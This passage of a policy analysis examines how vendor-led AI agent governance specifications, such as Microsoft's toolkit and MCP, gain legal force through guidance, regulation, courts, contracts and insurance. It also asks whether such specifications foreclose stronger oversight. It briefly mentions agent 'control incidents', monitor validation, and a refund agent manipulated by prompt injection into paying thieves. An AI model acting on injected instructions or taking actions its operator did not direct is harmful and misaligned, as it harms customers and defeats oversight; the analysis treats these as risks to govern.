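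A less drastic way to try a new rule is to write an extension, which is an optional addition to the protocol. The project encourages people to start with one where they can. The consumer group could design its authorisation field as an extension, and willing retailers could adopt it while staying compatible with everyone else. Other companies could ignore it, though, and the ones that most need to record who approved a payment may be the least interested in doing so.

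### Where Microsoft's toolkit stands

Microsoft has said that it hopes to move its Agent Governance Toolkit to a foundation, and the AAIF would be an obvious home. The AAIF had three projects at launch, six in early October 2026 and ten by the end of that month. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists the most recent arrivals as Agent Skills, Open Responses, OpenEnv and OpenSandbox. Microsoft's toolkit is not on the list, so Microsoft has not moved it to the AAIF, though it could have moved it to another foundation.

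The toolkit would probably qualify for the AAIF if Microsoft applied. In September 2026 the foundation announced an entry stage called Sandbox for projects that have working code, a named and active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a good argument for existing. The next stage would be harder to reach because it requires production use by two unaffiliated organisations and contributions from at least two organisations over six months. Rubinlake found that one person had done most of the toolkit's work.

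Microsoft's representative would be one of eight on the committee that examined the application. During the startup period, Anthropic, Block or OpenAI could veto the application. These companies would have a say in whether the foundation backed a competitor's rules for controlling agents.

Even a successful move to a foundation might not change who writes the rules. Sandbox projects get basic infrastructure and what Surtani calls "a neutral flag". If Microsoft's engineers remained the only people who could accept changes, they would still decide how much trust an agent loses for breaking a rule and what the toolkit does when nobody has loaded any rules. Companies that depend on the toolkit should therefore check who can approve changes to its code and who can replace those people, as well as which foundation hosts it.

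## How a private specification gains legal force

Giving a toolkit to a foundation changes who owns it, but companies can still ignore the toolkit's rules. A specification gains legal force only when an agency, a court or the parties to a contract rely on it. This can happen in five ways, not all of which are available for a document the vendor wrote itself.

| Route | Legal effect | Can a vendor's own specification enter directly? |
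|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Usually none, sometimes a defence against liability | Yes, if an agency or legislature names it |
| US incorporation by reference | A binding federal rule | Yes in law, but agencies have to prefer standards from consensus bodies |
| EU harmonised standards | A presumption that a product complies | No, a European standards body has to adopt the text |
| Common practice in court | Evidence for or against negligence | Yes, through wide use |
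| Contracts, audits and insurance | A duty to the other party | Yes, if the parties agree |

### Official guidance

An agency can publish advice that names a private specification as one way to follow it. The advice matters legally once a lawmaker attaches a consequence to it. California's regulations, for instance, require many businesses to honour a browser's opt-out signal, and the attorney general's office told them that Global Privacy Control counts as such a signal.

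A 2018 Ohio statute gives companies a defence against some negligence claims after a data breach if their security programme reasonably conformed to a framework listed in the statute. Several of these frameworks come from NIST, a federal agency, but the CIS Controls come from a private non-profit, the Center for Internet Security. When a publisher revises its framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version. The Center can therefore change the conditions for the defence without the legislature's approval.

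Texas has had a comparable rule for AI since January 2026. A company can avoid liability under the state's AI law if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. Microsoft could argue that its toolkit qualifies as such a framework, but the argument looks weak because the toolkit enforces a company's rules and leaves the company to work out which risks matter.

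Guidance also goes out of date. The NSA and CISA recommended a Kubernetes control that the project had already deprecated. A law that gave companies a defence for following that advice would have rewarded them for using the deprecated control.

### NIST's work on agents

In the United States, NIST is the obvious agency to name a specification for agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to help industry develop standards and keep the US in the lead at international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols, and to fund research on agents' security and identity. NIST thus intended from the start to support private standard-setting rather than replace it. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*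 (2026) adds that the agency will look for gaps and write voluntary guidelines to inform industry's standards, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source protocols.

NIST began by requesting information on agent security in January, and ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. NIST also invited comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation, and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular industries. The work on authorisation could eventually fill a gap in OpenTelemetry's conventions, which have no field for the person who authorised an agent. NIST staff returned to the subject in a series of posts, the first two of which were Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*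 (2026) in October.

Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. NIST then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in much of its work. Its long-standing topic page on AI was retitled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017) by the end of September 2026. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

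The definitions cover more than the new name suggests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an SI agent as a system that can take in information and act autonomously towards a goal. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so the retailer's refund agent would meet it. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

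These practices, which include validating the monitors, keeping evidence, and notifying the government and the public, come closer to stronger oversight than anything in Microsoft's toolkit. But they are voluntary, and they define a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so a refund that a thief obtained by prompt injection would not count. The practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its incident response guide.

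NIST published two more documents in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report proposes updating the incident response guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A week later NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, meant to give other standards a common language, with comments due by 18 December. A contract or test that requires resistance to prompt injection needs a definition of prompt injection, and many drafters will probably use NIST's.

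### Incorporation into federal rules

A federal agency can make a private document binding by incorporating it by reference, which means the rule names the document and its edition without reprinting the text. American car-safety rules do this with test methods from SAE International, an engineering association.

Suppose a banking regulator wanted every agent that moves money to have checks at the five points in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. If it had the statutory authority, the regulator would propose a rule incorporating the specification by reference and take public comments. The Office of the Federal Register would have to approve the incorporation, after checking that the people affected could reasonably obtain the document. Once the rule took effect, a bank that ignored the specification would be breaking federal law.

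The bank regulator could in principle do this with a document that Microsoft wrote alone, but the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where that is lawful and practical. The White House's Circular A-119 defines such bodies by their openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals process and consensus. MCP would do well on openness, since anyone can propose a change. It would have trouble with balance and appeals while two lead maintainers hold a veto for life and users have no seats.

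The rule would also cover only the edition that the regulator named, so if the project published a better one, the regulator would have to amend the rule. This stops a private body from rewriting the law, which Ohio's arrangement partly allows, but it works poorly for agents. A regulator that had incorporated the March 2025 version of MCP would have written that version's flawed registration method into federal law.

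An advantage of open specifications such as MCP is that anyone can read them for free. Companies often have to pay for the standards that bind them, and publishers have gone to court to keep charging for them. In 2023, a federal appeals court decided that a non-profit could give free online access to standards that had been incorporated into law.

A foundation can also obtain formal status for a specification before approaching a regulator. The joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) accepts finished specifications from approved outside organisations and puts them to a vote of national standards bodies. A Linux Foundation affiliate used this procedure for SPDX, a format for listing the components of a program, which became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. MCP could follow the same path, in which case national bodies would vote on a text that was already largely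 complete when they received it.

A vendor could also take its specification to a body other than ISO. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names IEEE, the OpenID Foundation and the ITU among the many organisations working on parts of the problem. Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect, but a vendor whose specification touches several parts of the problem may still be able to choose the body most likely to welcome it.

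### EU harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to standards. The European Commission starts the process with a formal request, which it sent to CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, in May 2023. National standards bodies nominate experts to write the drafts, then comment and vote on them. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

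From then on, if a supplier follows the standard, authorities have to presume that its hiring agent, for example, meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. They can rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence. The supplier may use a different method, but then it has to show that the method satisfies the Act. Suppliers of hiring systems assess their own compliance without an outside inspector, so most will probably want a published standard to cite if an authority questions their assessment.

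Microsoft can't submit its toolkit as a harmonised standard, because only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the European telecommunications body, can adopt one. But Microsoft's engineers can join national committees and propose text that resembles what the toolkit already does. European bodies can also adopt an ISO standard, but the Commission still has to decide whether it fits the Act, and it has already objected to ISO/IEC 42001.

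The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, didn't reach public comment until October 2025. CEN and CENELEC then allowed drafts that passed their first vote to skip the second. This saves months but removes a chance for national bodies to object.

If standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. EU legislators chose to give the standards bodies more time by postponing the high-risk duties to fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting those duties once standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reported that the amendment setting these dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before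 the original deadline for most high-risk uses.

### The two deadlines in Microsoft's launch post

When Microsoft released its toolkit in April 2026, it warned in its launch post that the EU's high-risk duties would begin in August and that Colorado's AI Act would become enforceable in June. The EU duties are now more than a year away, and Colorado's legislature replaced its act with a narrower law before the June date, so a company that hurried to install the toolkit for either reason could have waited.

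Colorado's original act would also have let a company that discovered and fixed its own violation defend itself by showing that it followed NIST's AI risk framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature repealed that defence with the rest of the act.

Both of Microsoft's dates were correct in April, but the episode is a reason to be wary of compliance mappings. Anyone writing a toolkit's checklist for the AI Act has to anticipate unfinished standards and a timetable that legislators may change. The retailer's duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine did start on schedule, in August 2026, but the retailer can meet it with a line of text on a web page and doesn't need a policy engine.

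### Singapore and China

Singapore relies on guidance that companies don't have to follow, although existing law still applies to whatever their agents do. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises companies to limit what agents can access, make named people accountable, add technical controls and inform users. A toolkit could implement much of the framework immediately because no standards body has to approve it first, but this also means nobody has to check whether the toolkit follows the framework's recommendations.

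China's government can turn a technical document into law more directly. Its national standards are either mandatory or recommended, and companies may not sell products that fail a mandatory one. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has specified how providers must label AI-generated content.

Even a recommended standard can be hard to avoid in China. Many companies need to register a generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the public. In February 2024 a government-backed standards committee published security requirements for such services, and officials used them when reviewing applications. Under these requirements, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. A revised version became a recommended national standard in November 2025.

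These are performance requirements, which are rare in Western standards for AI. They also show that what counts as safe depends on what is measured. The forbidden questions include political ones, and the limits apply to a model's answers, so an agent could pass while sending refunds to thieves.

### Reasonable care and *The T.J. Hooper*

A toolkit can matter in court even if no regulator acts. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. When lawyers argue about what counts as reasonable care, both sides often point to what others in the same business do, and a widely adopted toolkit makes common practice easier to prove.

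The leading American case on the limits of this argument concerns two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather service had broadcast a warning. Captains of other tugs heard it on their radios and took shelter, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working radio.

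In 1932 Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held tugs unseaworthy for lacking radios, even though most tug companies did not supply them at the time. Radios were cheap and would have kept the tugs' barges out of a storm. Hand reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful equipment, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

American courts still treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care that a judge or jury may reject. If most retailers run their agents behind a policy engine, a retailer can cite its own use of one in its defence, and if it doesn't use one, it will have to explain why. But a retailer can follow its competitors exactly and still lose. Medicine is the traditional exception, since courts have often let doctors' customary practice define reasonable care, but engineers who deploy agents have no similar claim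 to deference.

A toolkit's documentation may matter as much as its popularity. If a retailer ignored Microsoft's advice to run live systems in strict mode, a customer's lawyer could read that advice to the jury.

In a later case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand put the test as a formula. A precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

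B < P × L

Suppose strict mode would cost the retailer $20,000 a year in extra engineering, and the agent has a 2% chance each year of leaking customer data, which would do $3 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $3 million = $60,000 a year. If strict mode prevents half of these leaks, it saves $30,000, and leaving it off looks negligent. If it prevents only a quarter, it saves $15,000, and the retailer has a good argument for leaving it off. Without data on incidents, each side would have to hire an expert to guess what fraction of leaks strict mode prevents.

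Many injured people would never get a court to decide whether reasonable care includes governance tooling. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind that most bad refunds and rejected job applications cause. Customers may also have agreed to private arbitration when they opened an account. Most cases settle, so a ruling could take years.

### Contracts, audits and insurance

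A contract is the quickest way to make a specification binding, because it needs only two parties. For example, the major card companies wrote a security standard, PCI DSS, and made it a condition of accepting their cards. In 2010 Nevada began requiring businesses in the state that accept cards to comply with the current version of the standard. The card companies' council can therefore change those businesses' legal duties by issuing a new version.

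A large buyer could give a specification for AI agents legal force through its contracts, by requiring suppliers to check every tool call against written rules. Governments are among the largest buyers, and EU law allows the Commission to approve specifications from groups such as the IETF and W3C for use in public purchasing, provided they come from a non-profit with an open process. Microsoft's specification would have a better chance of approval if a foundation owned it. But a contract normally binds only its parties, so the buyer can sue a supplier that breaks its promise, while a shopper whose data leaks usually can't.

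Buyers rarely inspect a supplier's software, so they ask for an auditor's certificate. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) presents the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certification along with the Agent Control Specification. Microsoft also reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, holds a certification from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. That certification combines the ISO certificate with questionnaires that Microsoft completes and the alliance publishes. A buyer can learn a good deal from the questionnaires about how Microsoft runs its own service, but they don't cover an agent that the buyer builds with Microsoft's free toolkit.

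AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Its requirements include restricting unsafe tool calls and having a third party test those restrictions. An independent auditor reviews the company's controls, and the technical tests take place at least every three months. A company that passes gets a certificate to show customers and can apply for insurance against the agent's failures.

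A vendor's toolkit can supply evidence for such an audit, including its rules and its logs of blocked actions. Using the toolkit isn't enough to earn the certificate, because the auditor has to see how the company set it up. That review is an improvement on the A-to-F grade that Microsoft's toolkit gives its own installations.

The startup behind AIUC-1 has mixed incentives. Insurers lose money when certified agents fail, which gives the startup a reason to be strict that a government agency doesn't have. But the startup also needs customers, who may prefer an easier test. The insurance covers only losses that someone can claim for, so an agent that wrongly refuses thousands of small refunds may cost the insurer nothing. Comparing claims between certified and uncertified agents would be the best evidence of whether the standard works.

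Insurers can also enforce a specification after the fact. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, and the company agreed to the cancellation. An application form for agent insurance might ask whether a policy engine checks every action. A retailer could honestly answer yes without knowing that nobody had loaded any rules into the engine, and discover this only after a theft.

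Demand for this insurance may grow because ordinary policies are covering less. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

### Microsoft's AI Transparency Initiative

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an AI Transparency Initiative with organisations from several industries. It is based on the premise that companies can observe much of what happens around an AI model but often can't reconstruct how a request led to a result. The news-summary site AiSeek reports in *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026) that Microsoft will take a larger part in NIST's agent initiative, now called the SI Agent Standards Initiative, and contribute its research to standards development. Microsoft will also write open standards with more than 40 organisations, including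 Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars.

The proposed record is fuller than OpenTelemetry's default. It would include the instruction and permission an agent received, the model it ran on, the data and tools it used, and what it did. It should also distinguish between what the model reported and what an independent system observed. If the retailer's agent deleted the wrong customer's file, an investigator could use the record to find out who had authorised the deletion. Microsoft intends the company that runs the agent to keep the record when it changes models or suppliers. The company would also control access to the record, so a shopper or a regulator would still need a legal right to see it.

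AiSeek found no completed standard in the announcement and no breakdown of what each participant had agreed to do. Contributing research to NIST could lead to official guidance fairly soon, since NIST already wants industry to lead. An EU presumption of conformity would require a text from a European standards body. The participants could act sooner through their own contracts. KPMG sells audits, and Mastercard helped write the card industry's security standard and has enforced it on shops for two decades.

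## Whether vendor-led standards help or foreclose stronger oversight

KPMG and Mastercard could write a record-keeping rule into their contracts within months, while a European standard for the same record may take years. This head start could help regulators, because companies would already have the software that a stricter rule would require. It could also foreclose stronger rules by removing the practical chance to adopt them later. That could happen if a law bars stricter rules, if the cost of change makes them impractical, or if the public comes to believe the problem is already solved.

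### Foreclosure by law, cost and belief

Members of Congress have proposed laws that would bar stricter state rules. On 4 June 2026, two House members from opposite parties released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in a bill that would also override state AI laws.

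Both drafts would strengthen federal oversight while weakening state oversight. A state rule about refund agents might survive the House draft, since it would concern the use of AI, not the development of models. A toolkit can't bar such a rule. Its maker can tell legislators that the toolkit makes state rules unnecessary, but legislators would still have to vote to ban those rules, and a later legislature could repeal the ban.

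A weak protocol can block stronger standards without anyone voting to keep it, because each company that builds on it adds to the work of replacing it. This is why the proposed repair to MCP's launch command would have been so disruptive. Bucknall and colleagues argue that buyers also get used to the price of an insecure system. They may then refuse to pay more for a secure one, even if they would have paid that price had no cheaper system existed. Bucknall and colleagues expect security to be at least as hard to add to agent protocols as it was to the internet's. The models behind agents change every few months, so the weaknesses that attackers can exploit keep changing too, although a new model may also remove some of them.

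AI agents may make it cheaper to move between systems, as Marro and Torr argue in a paper that Microsoft helped to fund. Regulators can sometimes force a change even when switching is expensive. Marro and Torr recall that in 2004 the European Commission used antitrust law to make Microsoft disclose protocols it had kept to itself. By then Windows had dominated personal computing for years.

Foreclosure may be hardest to notice when people believe the matter is settled, because then nobody proposes stronger oversight for anyone to block. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how much they supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary measure companies might take and asked again. The measure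 was either weak (containers with 30% recycled content) or strong (70%), and either half or all of the companies took part (Malhotra, 2019).

In simulations based on the answers, supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company adopted a weak measure, and 4% when every company adopted a strong one. Universal adoption of the weak measure therefore accounted for 52 points of the 64-point drop. If people react to AI agents in the same way, the number of companies that install a governance toolkit could influence legislators more than whether those companies load any rules into it.

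Findings about plastic packaging may not apply to AI agents, and an opinion that changes during a survey may change back. By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found in two studies of practices such as selling cage-free eggs that a company's announcement could increase support for a law requiring the same practice, though the effect depended on people's politics. An announcement can suggest that companies are handling a problem, but it can also alert people to a problem they had never considered.

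The public does not seem to think that companies have settled the rules for AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, respondents on average preferred government to private authority, and safety to innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Trust in companies could weaken demand for regulation, but the evidence conflicts. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the industry mostly supported regulation less, while the seven-country survey found no significant link.

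### What free tooling could do for a regulator

The best argument for free tooling is that it makes controls cheap. A legislature can more easily require a precaution that costs little, as Let's Encrypt showed by making certificates free. Under Judge Hand's formula, too, a lower burden makes a precaution reasonable in more cases.

However, the price of the software is often the smaller part of the cost. In the earlier example, the toolkit was free, but strict mode cost the retailer $20,000 a year in engineering. Someone has to decide which customers an agent may refund and keep those rules up to date. Content Security Policy was also free, yet almost every site that used it set rules too loose to help. Free tools are therefore most useful for controls that work the same way everywhere, such as signing a log, and less useful for controls that depend on a company's own judgement. If a law merely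 required "governance tooling", a company might be able to comply by installing an engine with no rules in it.

Free tools also produce records in a common format, so an investigator could compare how often fifty retailers' agents refund the wrong person. But the default OpenTelemetry record doesn't identify the customer, and a regulator would need the right to see the records. Even that right may not be enough. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to document how they rank content, and early audits that Gamba and colleagues cite found significant gaps between the documents and what researchers could observe. Legislators would still have to write a good record-keeping law, though a common format would make it cheaper to follow.

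Vendor-led standards also let companies find out which rules are workable before anyone makes them compulsory. Microsoft's engine is fast enough that a company would struggle to argue that checking every tool call on a single machine makes its agent too slow. Kubernetes contributors learned from a failed control that most users needed only two or three policies. A regulator that had already written that control into law would have found it harder to apply the lesson.

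Vendors choose which experiments to run, though. If no vendor builds a way for shoppers to see what an agent did with their accounts, nobody learns whether it would work, and a legislator who proposes it will hear that it is untested. Vendors' tools are good evidence that the controls they contain are feasible, but a control's absence from those tools is very poor evidence that it is infeasible. Waiting for experiments also takes time. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents an economic model of activists, companies and regulators in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

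### How it could close off stronger rules

Critics argue that a popular toolkit determines which risks everyone worries about. Microsoft built its toolkit around OWASP's ten risks, and a company that adopts it will probably train its staff and brief its auditors on the same ten. An article published by the consultancy Thoughtworks argues that no vendor can credibly offer a governance framework that recommends against using its own products. Thoughtworks benefits from this argument because it sells advice to companies, but the point is fair. Microsoft published a frank account of what its toolkit can't do, but it usually recommends adding another control, when sometimes a person should do the task instead of an agent, such as handling refunds.

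The best reply to this argument is that other organisations can publish their own lists. The AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk whether or not OWASP mentions them, and NIST has drafted a taxonomy of attacks on agents. But NIST's taxonomy also focuses on security, and a second list written by the same profession is unlikely to include harms the first one missed, such as wrongly refused refunds.

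A second worry is that the toolkit's settings become the baseline for judging later proposals. If most companies record a tool's name but not the customer it affected, a rule requiring both looks like an extra burden. A proposal to stop recording the customer might have looked reckless if the first popular toolkits had recorded both.

A private baseline can also rise and help government ask for more. Over nine years, Google moved Chrome from small labels on unencrypted pages to full warnings, and the White House cited browser policies when it required federal websites to use encryption. Kubernetes, by contrast, still accepted dangerous pods by default in its August 2025 version, ten years after its first full release, because nobody with comparable power over its users insisted on a stricter setting. Chrome's example is therefore only limited reassurance about agents, since no company yet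 has a browser maker's power to refuse connections from those that are badly controlled.

Critics also say that vendor-led standards reward what vendors can measure. Buyers can compare the speed of a policy engine, the number of tests it passes and the grade on its dashboard. None of these would reveal that the refund agent was paying thieves. Gamba and colleagues describe a similar problem at YouTube, which began to favour watch time over clicks in about 2011. Watch time was a better sign than clicks that people liked a video, because people also click on misleading titles. More watch time also led directly to more advertising. Researchers still dispute whether it measures satisfaction.

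Public authorities can also choose bad measures, as China's count of refused questions shows. A bad measure does less damage when the people wrongly assessed under it can get it changed, regardless of who chose it.

### Four histories of tools that worked for users

In an August 2026 paper, Gamba and colleagues studied how people lose the ability to get such choices changed. They compared ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters, all promoted as acting for their users in fields where others had different interests. Often, companies or industry bodies then built a disputed choice into software or a technical standard, and people stopped seeing it as a choice. The researchers call this "depoliticization".

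Spam filtering is their clearest example. In the late 1990s, volunteers at organisations such as Spamhaus kept public lists of computers that sent junk mail. Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, including those of innocent senders. But the criteria were fairly open, blocked senders could ask to be removed, and people argued about the rules in public forums and in court.

From the mid-2000s, criminals sent spam from networks of hijacked home computers, and the large email providers responded with filters trained on their customers' mail. These filters work much better for recipients, but senders get no explanation when a message fails to arrive, and only the providers have the data needed to find out why. The industry also moved much of its coordination to M3AAWG, a working group that restricts membership and keeps its proceedings private, and the organised ability to challenge the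 filtering rules collapsed.

The history of ad blockers is more mixed. Volunteers still maintain public lists of advertisements to block, and Firefox can run them in full, but Chrome no longer can. Recommender systems never had an open period, because the platforms controlled both the data and the ranking software from the start.

Automated financial advisers developed under existing investor-protection law. They choose a portfolio based on clients' answers to questions about their finances and appetite for risk. Audits between about 2018 and 2020 found that some of the questions had no effect on the result and that companies could give the same client the same risk label but very different investments. Defaults also strongly influenced investors, and those who had previously held only shares stayed at one platform's default of 50% in shares.

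The European law MiFID II forced these companies to disclose how they assessed risk. They responded by shifting their discretion to the design of the questionnaire and the choice of default funds, where the law had less effect. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed applying conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms themselves but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

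From these histories, Gamba and colleagues derive three conditions for lasting challenge:

- Public observability: outsiders can get the information they need to judge the system without the company's cooperation.
- Independent infrastructure: they can put that knowledge to use on systems the company doesn't control.
- Governance that permits challenge: they have a formal way to contest a decision.

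### How strong is the evidence?

Gamba and colleagues chose cases that had developed in different ways, from lasting community control to complete foreclosure. This is a sensible way to build a theory but a weak way to test one, because they knew the outcomes when they chose the cases. With four cases and three conditions, it is also hard to tell which condition matters most. In the spam case, for example, all three failed over roughly the same period.

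The selection leaves out cases in which vendors' power mostly helped users. The spread of encrypted browsing would have been a useful test, since browser makers imposed the rules and gave website owners little formal say. The four technologies also differ from a governance toolkit. An ad blocker serves the person browsing, whereas the retailer installs the toolkit and the refund agent for its own purposes, so shoppers have no control over the toolkit to lose.

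The comparison between Chrome and Firefox is the paper's best evidence, because the lists and volunteers were the same and only the browser differed. It supports the claim that independent infrastructure matters. The financial advisers fit that claim less well, because their systems ran on infrastructure that clients never controlled, yet regulators still reopened the question of whose interests the advice served. Legal powers can apparently make up for a lack of independent infrastructure, at least for a while. Gamba and colleagues would reply that the companies soon regained much of their discretion.

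Gamba and colleagues also consider whether better classifiers won an arms race against spammers, Google redesigned its extensions for security, users chose the products they liked, or companies captured the regulators. They accept that each explanation may account for particular events but argue that none accounts for the whole pattern. However, they set aside the arms race too quickly for spam, where it is a strong explanation.

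Public lists were bound to work less well once spammers could send mail from huge numbers of hijacked computers. Better classifiers don't explain why the industry's forum keeps its proceedings private, although spammers would presumably read them if they were published. Gamba and colleagues concede that their cases can't show whether reducing spam required the loss of organised challenge.

They acknowledge other limits. Their cases come from the United States and Europe, and their account of agents is a forecast. They ask whether users will gain power but not whether users should, and an agent that obeys its user completely could help plan an attack. They offer no method for settling conflicts between users. They say what would count against their theory, such as a case in which organised challenge lasted without the three conditions.

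### The three conditions and agent tooling

Agent tooling partly meets the condition of public observability. Anyone can read the code of Microsoft's toolkit and the guide to its trust formula. MCP's maintainers publish their decisions and the discussions behind them, though the Agentic AI Foundation doesn't have to do the same for its decisions on budgets and membership. Outsiders can't see how agents behave in use. Gamba and colleagues note that only the provider running an agent can read its tool calls and data flows, so a consumer group that has studied the trust formula still can't count the customers harmed by trusted agents.

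Anyone with the skill can run their own MCP client and server, and the core of Microsoft's toolkit works without Microsoft's cloud. But most agents run on a provider's service, and the provider decides which servers they may call. If companies move from the free toolkit to managed policy engines, fewer people will run the software independently, even though they will still have the right to do so.

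Governance that permits challenge is the condition furthest from being met. An outsider can propose a change to MCP but has no formal way to challenge a decision as harmful to users. Microsoft still owns its toolkit, so a shopper has even less standing to challenge decisions about it.

Agent protocols also reached this stage quickly. The main ad-blocking list ran for five years before the company behind Adblock Plus introduced a paid scheme for acceptable ads, and the volunteer spam lists ran for eight years before M3AAWG was formed. MCP had an industry foundation after about a year. Users had little time to organise, but companies have also had less time to build products that depend on the present rules.

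### Kubernetes, OpenTelemetry and browsers compared

The earlier cases give some idea of when public rules follow private ones.

| Case | Who set the defaults | Who tested conformance | Standing for outsiders | Did public rules rise later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Project contributors, though vendors could be stricter | Vendors ran the tests and CNCF reviewed the results | User companies had places at CNCF, but the public had none | Mostly as advice, binding only on US defence systems |
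| OpenTelemetry | Project contributors | No product certification like the one for Kubernetes | Anyone could propose a field, but contributors decided | EU logging duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027, for separate reasons |
| Web encryption | Browser makers, hosting companies and site owners | Browsers checked each connection | Public debate, but no public body to hear appeals | Yes, for US federal websites |
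| Content Security Policy | Each website's owner | Browsers enforced policies without judging their quality | Public comment at W3C | Mostly no |
| Chrome extensions | Google | Google | No formal standing for consumers | No |
| Privacy signals | Browser makers | State officials investigated companies | Privacy advocates joined the Do Not Track talks | Yes, in California and several other states |

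Binding rules followed most clearly for encryption and privacy signals. In both cases a government could require one simple act that browsers already supported, either encrypting the connection or honouring the signal. Requiring agent toolkits to block every action when nobody has loaded any rules could be just as simple. A rule against unreasonable refunds would be much harder to write.

The results don't track outsiders' standing as closely as Gamba and colleagues' theory might suggest. Privacy advocates had a place in the Do Not Track talks, which failed, and the signal gained force only when California legislated. Web encryption standards rose even though outsiders had little formal power over them. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that giving outsiders a seat in a private body is a poor substitute for a government willing to act.

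No row contains a clear case of a private standard making a stronger public rule impossible. Kubernetes kept its permissive default although no law prevented a stricter one. A weak standard that persists through inertia can leave people just as exposed as one that blocks stronger rules, but it is easier to change.

### Measures that keep stronger rules possible

Legislators could write laws that set required outcomes and let companies choose their tools. A law might allow no more than one refund in 10,000 to go to the wrong person, for example. Companies could then replace a toolkit without waiting for an amendment. They also couldn't comply just by moving their discretion to a setting the law doesn't cover, as the financial advisers did.

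Checking the result would take a long time. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen refunds is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, an inspector would have to check about 30,000 refunds and find no errors to bring that chance down to 5%. At five minutes each, the work would take 2,500 hours, more than a year for one person. The main objection is that companies wouldn't know in advance which precautions were enough. They would probably ask for a list of approved methods, which could bring a vendor's toolkit back into the law.

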